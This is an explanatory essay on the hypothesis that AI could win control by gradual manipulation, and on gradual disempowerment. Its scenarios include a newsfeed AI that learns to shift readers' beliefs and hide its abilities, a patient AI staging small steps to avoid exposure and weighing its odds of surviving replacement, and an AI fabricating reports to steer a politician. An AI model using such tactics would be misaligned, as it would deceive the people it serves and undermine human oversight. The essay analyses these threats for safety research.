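# Gradual AI manipulation and human desensitisation to AI

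## The claim and what it would take

The gradual manipulation hypothesis is the claim that a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) could get people to accept its control by influencing them in steps too small to alarm them. It is part of a wider debate in AI safety about how humans might lose control of AI systems. In most scenarios in that debate, the loss is sudden because a system becomes far more capable in a short time or many systems turn on their operators at once. In the gradual scenario, people read what the AI writes, take its advice, come to think a little better of it and give it a little more to do, with nothing dramatic happening on any particular day. After some years, the AI makes decisions that people used to make.

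A related question, whether people are already growing used to AI in ways that would aid gradual manipulation, is easier to study. Desensitisation, a weaker response to AI after repeated exposure, could happen without manipulation, simply because chatbots have become ordinary.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that manipulation could help AI systems evade oversight in a loss-of-control scenario. Nobody has tested the gradual hypothesis as a whole, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the experiment would take years and a positive result would mean having caused the harm being studied. Researchers can test parts of the hypothesis, but they first need to separate them.

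### Six links

Imagine a city office that decides claims for housing benefit. In its first year with an AI assistant, the assistant summarises each claimant's file for a caseworker. In the second year it adds a recommendation, grant or refuse, and the caseworker signs. By the fourth year the assistant decides, and a person looks only at appeals. Suppose also that the assistant, for whatever reason, tends towards a larger role for itself and writes its summaries accordingly. For manipulation to explain how the office got from the first year to the fourth, six things have to be true:

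1. The AI reaches people through channels they use.
2. It can move them.
3. Small movements add up.
4. Nobody notices in time.
5. Changed opinions become a real transfer of authority.
6. The transfer is hard to reverse.

The assistant can easily reach the caseworkers, because reading summaries is their job. Reaching people is harder elsewhere. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view already formed is harder still. AI used in government work can avoid the attention problem. Nearly all governments in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, have adopted AI, according to the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026). Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, examined the Canadian federal government's public list of its 409 AI systems and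 found that departments ran 86% of them internally, for efficiency. Officials are the audience for much of what these internal systems produce.

The best-supported link is that AI can persuade people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and others. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive. They also raised nearly three times as much real money for a charity as professional fundraisers did, although *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) points out that the sums at stake were fractions of a pound.

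Whether small shifts add up depends on how fast they fade. Suppose an assistant's summaries shift a caseworker's view by 1 point on a 100-point scale each week, and a fixed share of the accumulated shift lasts into the next week. If half lasts, the total never exceeds 2 points, but if 95% lasts, it climbs towards 20. An assistant with a tiny weekly effect could therefore be harmless or highly influential, and researchers couldn't tell which from a one-day experiment.

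Somebody might also notice the manipulation. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, one public servant described a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot assistant summarise an assessment. The summary was completely different from the original, and the social worker caught the error only because she read it. The interviewee thought the client might otherwise have got the wrong care plan. It would be much harder to catch, from a single file, a summary in which every sentence is true but the selection leans one way. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have every practical reason to trust what the system tells them, as they would not with a salesman, so the central question is whether they notice that something is off and care enough to pursue it.

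Even if every caseworker comes to admire the assistant, the staff still make the decisions until a manager rewrites the procedure or they stop reading the files. Handing decisions to the assistant would hardly count as giving it control if the office could undo the change in an afternoon. The change becomes hard to undo when the people who knew how to assess a claim have left and the office can no longer clear its caseload without the assistant. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is hopeful, arguing that slow change gives people time to understand a problem as it unfolds and to respond far better than they could today. That is a fair point about most slow problems, but it is weaker here because it assumes that people's judgement of the change stays sound while it is happening, which the hypothesis denies.

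Since all six links must hold, moderate confidence in each gives low confidence in the whole. Someone who gives each link an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain a chance of 0.8^6, or about 26%. Each estimate has to assume the earlier links hold because the links are not independent. For example, an AI good enough to change people's minds about benefit policy may also be good enough to talk them out of their suspicions.

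### Persuasion, manipulation and ordinary influence

Anything an assistant writes has some effect on its reader, so the word "manipulation" has to pick out something narrower than influence.

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, including by giving reasons they can inspect. It does not have to be planned, and Burtell and Woodside (2023) deliberately leave intent out of their definition in *Artificial Influence*. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the language model he was testing was sentient, which Google had not intended.

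Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat it as the harmful part of persuasion. They distinguish it from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices, and from nudging, which changes how choices are presented. Whether manipulation must be secret is disputed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes it as often covert, hiding the influencer's intentions, while *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) notes that at least one philosopher has offered counterexamples to the secrecy requirement. The latter paper also acknowledges that manipulation and honest persuasion are hard to separate in practice, because many conversations contain both.

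Ordinary influence is any influence that involves neither argument nor deception, such as the order of items on a form, a friendly tone, or a colleague's habit of mentioning the rent arrears first.

Suppose a claimant in the benefits office missed three appointments because she was in hospital. If the assistant openly argues for refusal and gives its reasons, that is persuasion, and the caseworker can respond to the argument. If it mentions the appointments first because the form does, that is ordinary influence. If it leaves out the hospital letter because caseworkers accept its recommendation more often when the summary omits such letters, that is manipulation, even though every sentence left in the summary is true. Linch (2026) lists this kind of selective truth as a separate form of influence, alongside lying and emotional pressure, in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*.

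The assistant's designers need not have intended this. If an office trains its assistant on how often caseworkers accept its recommendations, the training rewards whatever makes caseworkers more likely to accept them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concluded that researchers could not rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it, because researchers lacked an agreed definition of manipulation and reliable tools to measure it.

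The distinction affects how much an experiment can prove. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro and found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successful it was. Counting those tactics in a transcript is therefore a poor way to measure influence. A large measured change in opinion doesn't prove manipulation either, since good arguments also change opinions.

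### Accepting control in opinion, in habit and in law

People can accept an AI's control in opinion, by telling a pollster that the AI should decide, or in habit, by doing what it recommends. Acting on a system's output is called reliance, whatever the person says about trusting the system. A caseworker who calls an AI assistant useless but signs 98 of its 100 recommendations relies on it. A government can also accept an AI's control in law, through an official act that gives the system authority.

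People's opinions about AI can differ from their habits in using it. Public servants interviewed for *Fault Lines* rejected the use of AI for decisions about benefit payments, but interviewees in the same study said that their colleagues relied too heavily on AI output without thinking it over. Burtell and Woodside borrow a related distinction from 1950s psychology between an opinion, which is the answer a person usually gives to a question, and an attitude, which is the inclination to approach or avoid something. They expect the worst effects of persuasion to come through attitudes, because attitudes are more closely tied to what people do.

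The United Arab Emirates is an example of the legal route. In April 2026 its government announced that it would move half of its sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks by itself. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister as saying that AI models now analyse, recommend and act "without human intervention", a sequence much like the history of the invented benefits office. The government will judge its ministers partly on how fast they adopt the change. Dubai Media Office reported that the Cabinet approved the list of services to go first in May. According to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026), the Cabinet approved a full strategy in November, which includes training 80,000 federal employees in AI and cutting the time that government operations take by at least half.

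Human leaders announced the policy in public and gave efficiency as the reason, so none of this is evidence of manipulation. It does show that a large formal transfer of tasks can happen quickly and in the open, so nobody can infer how an AI system gained authority just from the fact that it has it. Public records may not reveal this either. Das and colleagues found that the Canadian list obscures how much discretion officials exercise over the systems they run, which an outsider would need to know to distinguish a summariser from a decision-maker.

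### Four things called desensitisation

Writers on AI use "desensitisation" and its everyday synonyms to describe at least four different changes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| What changes | How a researcher could measure it | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Record people's unease when they meet an AI system, then repeat the encounter | The first automated refusal upsets the staff; the hundredth does not |
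| Concern | Ask the same survey question about worry over AI, year after year | Caseworkers stop raising the subject at meetings |
| Checking | Plant errors in the system's output and count how many people catch | Caseworkers open fewer of the original files |
| Baseline | Ask people what is normal and compare their answers with old records | New staff assume that nobody ever read the whole file |

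Weaker feeling is close to what psychologists call habituation, a declining response to a repeated stimulus. Researchers have long studied less checking in work on automation, where they call it automation complacency or automation bias. A shifting baseline is different in kind, because people may be as alert as ever but not notice slow change, since they judge the present against the recent past.

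The four can even move in opposite directions. A person who has used a chatbot daily for two years may feel no unease when it speaks, yet worry more about AI than before because they have seen what it can do. A weaker response can also be reasonable. If the assistant's error rate has fallen by 90%, a caseworker who checks fewer summaries may be using her time well. To show that desensitisation helps an AI gain control, a study would have to find that people's vigilance fell further than the system's record justified.

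### Reading the studies

Most of the persuasion evidence comes from experiments with a common design. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to talk with an AI or to join a control group that does something else, and everyone rates the statement again. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, in politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a difference at the end that is larger than chance would produce comes from the conversation. Surveys of chatbot users don't assign people at random. If a survey finds that heavy users trust AI more, using it may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted it may use it more.

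In the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, the control group read information cards that were slanted, as the AI's conversations were. The difference between the groups therefore measures how much a slanted conversation adds to slanted reading. It might well have been larger if the control group had read nothing.

Simon describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in the UK in which conversations with AI moved political attitudes by around 10 points out of 100, compared with a control group. That average could mean that everybody moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 and the rest didn't move, and the benefits office would face a different situation in each case.

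Studies with different scales often report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are. When answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If the SD on some question is 25 points, a 10-point shift is 0.4 SD, which would move someone from the middle of the group to above about two-thirds of it. Opinion surveys instead use percentage points, which measure changes in the share of people who give an answer. If support for AI deciding benefit claims goes from 40% to 44%, it has risen by 4 percentage points, or a tenth of its starting level.

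### Three positions

One position is that slow manipulation would work. Among recent writers, Linch comes closest to this view, calling superhuman AI manipulation a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. A second position is that AI would gain control without any manipulation, as people delegate to it in many separate decisions that each make sense at the time. Researchers call this process gradual disempowerment. The third is that slow manipulation would fail. The best current evidence for this view is in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), which notes that AI systems beat expert persuaders in studies but that there is no sign of comparable persuasion in the real world. Linch accepts much of this, placing today's systems somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional in persuasive ability when real-world influence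 is considered alongside laboratory results. Linch and the sceptics disagree mostly about how long that will remain true.

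## The case that an AI could win control by slow influence

The argument that an AI could talk its way into power began with a single conversation. Around 2002, some people who discussed the dangers of AI proposed keeping it on a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, answered that an AI smarter than any human would persuade somebody to let it out, and he offered to act this out. He played the AI, and a volunteer who didn't believe that talk alone could sway him played the gatekeeper. They typed to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, as long as he kept talking. Yudkowsky could promise him anything within the fiction but nothing real in return for letting the AI out, and would pay him $10 for holding out ($20 in the second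 game).

Yudkowsky won both games. He later played three more, after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could win, and won one of them. Outsiders don't know how he did it, because the players agreed to reveal only the outcome. He called the early results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five games are some evidence that a person who has firmly decided to refuse can still be persuaded. They are weaker evidence about slow influence, because the gatekeeper knew that his opponent wanted to change his mind and knew which decision to guard, whereas a caseworker reading her fortieth summary of the day knows neither.

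The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), lists six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world, including hacking, technology research and social manipulation, by which he means skill at modelling people and at rhetoric. An AI with that skill could recruit human supporters, talk its way past gatekeepers and persuade states to adopt a policy. Persuasion is one part of a longer plan in his scenario, in which the AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, prepares in secret while behaving cooperatively, and acts openly once nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls the switch from cooperating to openly pursuing its own goals the treacherous turn.

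Bostrom allows that a superintelligence might gain power by hijacking political processes or biasing the flow of information, but he thinks this may be "unnecessarily slow" for a system that could build its own machines. Slow influence therefore matters most for an AI that is very good with people and still needs them.

Burtell and Woodside describe a scenario, requiring no secret plan, in which machines hold most of the persuasive power in society and people's beliefs come to follow what the machines put out. What people believe would then depend on the few who administer the systems, or on whatever the systems' incentives reward, such as beliefs that make customers more predictable or profitable. A company has a commercial reason to stop its AI from stating obvious falsehoods, since customers would stop relying on it, but much less reason to stop falsehoods that customers are unlikely to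 catch.

Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, makes the most direct recent version of this case. Linch's claim about early takeover routes, published in December 2026, rests on a forecast that AI could become much more persuasive than the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so soon. Linch adds that AI persuasion could be catastrophic even without a takeover, for example by spreading false beliefs just when people have to manage the arrival of superhuman AI, and concludes that people should do much more to counter it.

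Linch's idea of persuasion includes changing what people attend to, how they see themselves and what they expect others to do, as well as winning arguments. A general who comes to believe that all the other generals support a coup has a reason to support it too, and if enough generals believe this, the belief becomes true. Likewise, an official who would not otherwise defer to an AI might do so after hearing that every other department already does.

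Tadepalli quotes an October 2023 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated, given recent evidence that AI is speeding up that research. This weakens the case for slow influence in particular, because an AI that can rapidly improve its successors may have quicker ways to gain power.

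### How a newsfeed could learn to change its readers

These accounts explain why influence might lead to control, but include little about how a system would come to exert it slowly. In a thought experiment that fills this gap, a company chooses the stories in a newsfeed read by billions of people and is accused of bias. In response, it lets readers label each story as biased or unbiased, and trains an AI to pick stories that earn the "unbiased" label. The label records only what a reader thinks of the story, so from the first day the AI learns to make stories seem fair to people with their own prejudices. The company also wants the AI to plan ahead, so it scores the AI on the labels collected over a month.

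That last decision changes what the AI can gain. The function b(s, θ) measures how biased a story s seems to a reader with beliefs θ. The AI's task is to minimise the total of b over all readers and all days of the month. It can do this by matching each day's story to a reader's current beliefs. It can also choose today's story to change her beliefs so that later stories seem less biased to her.

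Suppose an AI shows a reader one story a day and is scored on how many she labels unbiased. She currently has an 80% chance of giving a story that label. One provocative story has only a 50% chance, but it would shift her outlook so that she labels 90% of later stories unbiased. An AI scored on a single day should avoid that story. Over 30 days, leaving her outlook unchanged yields 24 labels on average, while showing her the provocative story first yields 0.5 + 29 × 0.9 = 26.6. Changing her outlook produces a higher average score over any period longer than four days.

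The AI could find this strategy by trial and error. It first finds readers who are easy to please, perhaps because they have strong political prejudices, and tricks that work on them, such as placing one blatantly slanted story among twenty others so that the others look fair. It then learns that some stories change what people believe, and uses them to move certain kinds of reader towards beliefs that make them easy to please. With enough experience, it learns to do this with everyone, adjusting the stories to each person.

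The thought experiment responds to the optimistic argument that an AI with bad values would give itself away by telling clumsy lies before it learned to tell convincing ones. The newsfeed AI has no such clumsy phase because it never switches from honesty to lying. It might even come to conceal its abilities in the same way. If readers are angry to learn that a machine wrote their news and rate its stories lower, the AI may learn to write stories that look more mechanical than they need to.

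This is sound as a point about incentives. Burtell and Woodside also cite simulations at the University of California, Berkeley, in which a recommender system shifted users' preferences away from how they would have developed naturally, though they add that nobody knows whether real systems do this. But an AI with no reason to hide would manipulate openly, so its developers could test it on simulated readers whose beliefs they can inspect. The newsfeed AI also collects many labels over the month but gains no authority. For it to gain control, its reward would have to grow with its role, as might happen if a benefits office trained its assistant to win the caseworkers' agreement.

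### Why a patient AI would take small steps

A patient AI is one that weighs results years away almost as heavily as results tomorrow. A dramatic appeal, such as asking a government to hand over its power grid, would reveal what it was after, and if the appeal failed, its operators would probably shut it down. A small step that fails looks like an ordinary mistake, and the AI can try another.

How much an AI gains by moving slowly depends on the risk of exposure at each step. Suppose a single dramatic appeal has a 30% chance of success, and the AI could reach the same position through 100 small steps that work unless somebody uncovers the campaign. If each step carries a 0.5% risk of exposure, the AI has about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of completing all 100. At a 2% risk per step, that chance falls to about 13%, and the dramatic appeal is more likely to succeed. Small steps are therefore safer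 only if each is very hard to detect. One discovery late in the campaign could also lead investigators back through all the earlier steps.

Holders of this position think an AI could keep the risk that low because it would have advantages no human propagandist has had. A political campaign sends the same advertisement to millions of people or pays volunteers to knock on doors one at a time. An AI can hold a separate conversation with each person, without tiring, and remember what that person said last year. Burtell and Woodside compare a doctor, who may see a patient every few months, with an AI that can check in as often as works best and adjust its advice to what has worked on all its other patients. An AI can also draft many replies and send the one most likely to persuade. Its speed matters too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that coached human experts could match an AI that had to write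 at human speed and length.

Burtell and Woodside also list disadvantages. An AI has no body language, and it can't speak from experience about a restaurant meal, for example. People may distrust it because it is new or because they distrust the company that runs it. In 2023 it was also unclear whether people would conform to an AI's views in private as they do to the views of people around them.

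An AI's control over the information a person receives could matter more than all of these. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI system is trying to turn her against a longtime adviser. Over a month, her chief of staff remarks that the adviser has been absent a lot, a think-tank report criticizes his record, and emails from constituents demand action on the issue he told her to ignore. The AI fabricated the report and wrote some of the emails. When she asks it for evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest it can find. She has learned to listen to it because the last time she ignored its advice, her state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Even if she checked the claim against half a dozen sources, the AI might have shaped all of them.

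A critic replying to that essay said the danger should be called deference to a competent adviser, not "persuasion". The critic also pointed out that human advisers exaggerate and have political biases, and that democracies have survived them. The essay's author answered that a biased human adviser reaches few decision-makers, who still do most of the checking themselves, while an AI could advise many of them and also summarise the documents they would use to check its advice. This is a good but partial answer. It makes the argument depend less on the AI's eloquence and more on how much of a person's information passes through it, which is easier for an outsider to measure.

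An AI might not need to deceive anyone to gain control. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that really is in their interests and show them the evidence. A very capable AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the person and itself. Binder treats this honest method as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, since any skill at manipulation would add to it. An assistant would be using this method if it offered to decide the simple claims for a manager and this really saved the manager 200 hours a month.

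### Changing human values in the open

Most of these scenarios involve concealment, but Katja Grace's *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (2024) describes an AI that has little to gain from it. People's tastes and customs change constantly, from opera to rock and roll or from large families to small ones, and an AI with unusual values could try to steer those changes. Grace's example is an AI that likes red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a flag, start a slang word or make videos. If it talks with billions of people a day, it could mention the stripes approvingly or imply that fashionable people like them.

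Grace argues that slow influence may be a better bet for an AI than hiding and waiting for a chance to seize the world. Partial success has value, since taking over 1% of the world might be worth about 1% of the future in expectation. Any AI too weak to take over probably gains more by openly spreading its values than by pretending to have ordinary ones. If that is right, people should expect to see many attempts to change human values well before AI is capable of a takeover.

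Visible attempts are easier to resist, but the argument no longer requires that people fail to notice in time, as the gradual manipulation hypothesis does. In Grace's variant, people can notice the change and not mind, as they rarely mind when slang changes. The open methods are also persuasion or ordinary influence, which few laws or company rules would forbid, but an AI that praises stripes in passing during a conversation about something else comes closer to manipulation.

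Grace doesn't assume the outcome would be bad. If people enjoy communicating and an AI gradually reshapes their symbols to suit its own odd preferences, both sides may be better off. At worst, though, Grace thinks humanity could lose nearly everything it values before any AI was close to taking over. One reader suggested that the outcome depends on how much the AI wants. People with other interests could live alongside an AI content with plenty of striped objects, but not one that wanted everyone to spend their lives making stripes.

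### What the case assumes

The case is well argued on two of its six links: that AI systems reach the people who matter, and that they can persuade them. A third link is that people wouldn't notice. The politician's story gives a reason to worry about this, but only if one AI, or several that cooperate, is behind everything she reads.

It is mostly an assumption that small effects add up. The newsfeed thought experiment stipulates that a story changes a reader's beliefs and that the change lasts long enough for the AI to be rewarded for it. If her outlook drifted back within two days, the provocative story would lose labels, and the AI would learn not to influence her.

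*Slightly super persuasion will do* gives the fullest defence of the claim that an AI could turn influence into authority. The essay answers a sceptic who compared power to an efficient market and argued that a society can't be taken over suddenly, the way a hacker takes over a computer, because people adapt to new tricks and push back. It replies that human dictators have taken over whole countries, so an AI could do the same by helping a human ally. The AI could back many allies at once and drop those who made no progress. It could also wait for a crisis, as Lenin failed for years until he got his chance during a war.

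History does show that persuasion combined with a crisis can give someone control. But revolutions are sudden and obvious, so they are poor evidence that control could be transferred in steps too small to alarm anyone. The essay also concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. A reader asked what an AI would do with its power if it couldn't run a civilisation without humans. Another answered that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots that could replace human workers, and then take over. In that answer, slow persuasion prepares for a takeover by other means, much as in Bostrom's plan.

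The claim can also become true by definition. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains that an AI has one of his "superpowers" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Saying that an AI with a superpower in social manipulation could win control therefore nearly repeats the definition. The same problem arises with a "sufficiently capable" AI if success is the only test of whether it is capable enough.

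Linch avoids this by defining superhuman persuasion as being meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects. The examples include an AI much better at politics than Bill Clinton and much better at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai, China's first premier. The definition doesn't require secret phrases that seize control of a listener's mind. On this definition the claim could turn out false, because an AI might easily outdo Clinton and still fail to make a country give up control. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading-group guide, made a similar objection to Bostrom. He asked whether a superintelligence might compare to people as an elephant does to a mouse, with a far larger brain but no control of the world.

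### Whether an AI could afford to wait

Bostrom's takeover scenario begins with a superintelligence that has no rivals and so can take its time. An AI with rivals might not be able to wait, because another system could expose its campaign or win over the same officials first. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* accepts that competing AIs might help people see through a lie, but doubts that people could rely on them, since the AIs might collude or be unable to check one another's work. Even after an exposure, politicians who stopped trusting AI might lose to those who kept using it. These doubts are reasonable, but collusion is a strong assumption, and a campaign that has to last for years gives rivals, auditors and disgruntled employees more time to discover it.

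Replacement is a more immediate problem, because AI companies release new models several times a year. Suppose a campaign takes five years, and each year there is a 50% chance that the operators replace the AI with one that doesn't share its goals. The AI would have about a 3% chance (0.5^5) of lasting the full five years, even if nobody suspected anything. Such an AI would do better to try the dramatic appeal, with its 30% chance, or to follow Grace's advice and spread its values while it can. A slow campaign makes sense only if the AI expects its successors to share its goals, or if it can influence how people train them.

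This objection mostly doesn't apply to the newsfeed version, because the pressure to change readers comes from the monthly score and doesn't depend on any particular model surviving. If the company replaced the AI every six months but kept the score, each new model would have the same incentive, and its readers would already have read months of its predecessor's stories. No AI would have to plan more than a month ahead. Without a long-term plan, however, nothing would steer readers towards accepting AI control unless their acceptance raised the score.

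## The case that people hand over control without being manipulated

The newsfeed AI had no reason to lead its readers towards AI control. According to the theory of gradual disempowerment, people hand over control themselves to save money, work faster or keep up with rivals, so nothing needs to lead them there. Its proponents accept that AI systems may manipulate people along the way.

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is an early version of this case. It distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but trial and error can't help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects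 it to become much better at winning votes than at helping voters think.

People would try to use this power through proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. A city that wants less crime might train its systems to reduce complaints about crime. The streets might become safer for a while, but eventually the easiest way to reduce complaints would be to hide police failures and discourage people from complaining. Likewise, investors who wanted to do good with their profits would end up with advisers who manipulated them into thinking they had done good.

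At first people would correct these problems by choosing better proxies or banning particular abuses. As the systems grew more complex, that work would also become too hard for people, who would hand it to AI systems with proxies of their own. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer, educated people would disagree about whether the world was improving, and any state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

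The systems in this story often manipulate people, but as with the newsfeed, they do so because it raises their scores, and people lose control as a by-product.

Christiano also describes a more violent ending, in which training produces some systems that try to expand their own influence. They would do well at first by being useful and looking harmless. Then a war or a natural disaster could set off a chain of failures from which people couldn't recover. In a quieter variant, military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, and it suggests that delegation and deliberate takeover could be stages of the same process. People who have already delegated most of their work for ordinary reasons are badly placed to resist an AI that is trying to take over.

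### Why each handover makes sense

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with the chatbot Claude, predicts that before AI can do whole jobs alone, people will compete using teams of humans and AI assistants. Once every company has such teams, the slowest member of each is usually the person who has to approve the AI's work.

Suppose 100 insurers use AI to settle claims, and each employs people to approve the decisions. An insurer that drops this step saves £1 million a year, but people lose some say over how insurance works. Suppose each such loss is worth £5 million a year, shared equally among the 100 companies. The insurer gains £1 million and bears only £50,000 of the loss, so all 100 drop the step. Each company then saves £1 million a year but loses £5 million, because it bears £50,000 for each of the 100 handovers. If one insurer alone rehired its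 approvers, it would give up £1 million to recover £50,000.

No manager in this example has made a mistake or believed anything false. Better information wouldn't change their decisions, but a rule binding all 100 companies would. The result depends on the invented numbers. If each handover cost society £500,000 instead of £5 million, every company would be better off, and much past automation has probably been like that.

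Large-scale delegation to AI could be hard to reverse. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared it to hiring 100 billion employees and handing all the work to them. People would have no other way to get the work done, the system would be powerful enough to stop people from taking the work back, and almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world would oppose the change.

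*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, however much work AI does. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the authority back. The insurers haven't reached permanent disempowerment as long as a regulator could make them rehire their approvers.

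### How the loss could spread through the economy, the state and culture

Jan Kulveit and colleagues named the process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises their account, in which people lose influence in three areas as AI overtakes human experts. In the economy, people lose their jobs and their part in business decisions. In culture, AI-generated content changes how ideas spread and may exploit human weaknesses. In politics, the state becomes an effective AI-run bureaucracy without democratic participation.

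Losing control in one area makes losing it in the others more likely, because institutions have served people partly out of need for them. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that Western states have treated their citizens well because freedom and private property were the best recipe for growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. If citizens lived on government payments, many would have to become full-time activists, since lobbying for more would be their only way to get ahead.

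States funded by oil are a partial precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such states have little incentive to look after their people, and that governments funded by taxes on AI would be in the same position. It recommends passing those taxes before governments lose the incentive to share the money. The paper also asserts that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia. Most Saudi citizens are fairly well off and have very little say in how the country is run. Their situation is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because comfortable people may not notice or mind that they have lost their influence.

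Culture affects what people are willing to accept. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly critical of Kulveit and colleagues, but it agrees that cultures have until now had to keep people alive and productive in order to last. Once AI does the work, a culture that harms people could survive.

The same essay tries to make the strongest case for the theory by describing how acceptance might spread. Companies gain an advantage by letting AI do more, and people prefer beliefs that make sense of what they already do. They come to think it reasonable for an AI to pursue some of its own preferences, and they choose assistants that play down the risks. A minority still wants truthful assistants, but everyone else takes warnings about the risks as an attack. Opinion surveys in such a society would show growing acceptance of AI control, just as they would if an AI had manipulated public opinion.

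### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes a related idea, the accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. The usual alternative, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, is that one abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe.

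The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and mass surveillance has spread through democracies as well as authoritarian states. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to handle. Manipulation by AI assistants is only one of the problems in the scenario, so preventing it would leave the other weaknesses in place. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, whereas a society that lost its influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe might keep running smoothly.

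The same reasoning can apply to a single person. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who read the replies one at a time would approve them all. But over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them, and the user finds it harder to consider others. Li and colleagues use "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a whole history of use.

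Li and colleagues' October 2026 paper draws its evidence from research on social media. In one study, people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage online became more likely to express it again. In another, some teenagers felt better when they used social media, some felt worse and some felt much the same, so an average effect near zero could hide harm to some of them. Li and colleagues hypothesise that chatbots might have stronger effects because they write each reply for one person and may remember earlier conversations. Their argument is a good reason to test assistants over long periods. It is less relevant to control, because a user can come to distrust other people without giving an AI any authority. Their most relevant point is that an institution that repeatedly relies on similar AI recommendations could build the same bias into many decisions.

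### Could owners, voters and honest AIs prevent it?

An AI is aligned, in the usual sense, if it does what its developers or users intend. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that alignment would remove most of the danger. People would still own the companies and the machines, so they would receive the income that AI produced, and governments could tax it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, raised the same objection. Leaders could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose their power, and only a few dozen people in governments and AI companies would have to agree on a response. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

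The critical essay concludes that a few people might well end up with nearly all the power. It guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either that concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for the years that gradual disempowerment would take, since millions of AI systems could be working on the problem.

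Kulveit replied in the comments that formal power doesn't always bring real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs duties in the 13th century. The king then had a large say in the duties and could spend the money, but today's king has almost no say. A government's AI might similarly serve the institution while the ministers in charge approve whatever it proposes. Ownership is also only as secure as the state that enforces it. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, Duvenaud discusses how property rights could erode.

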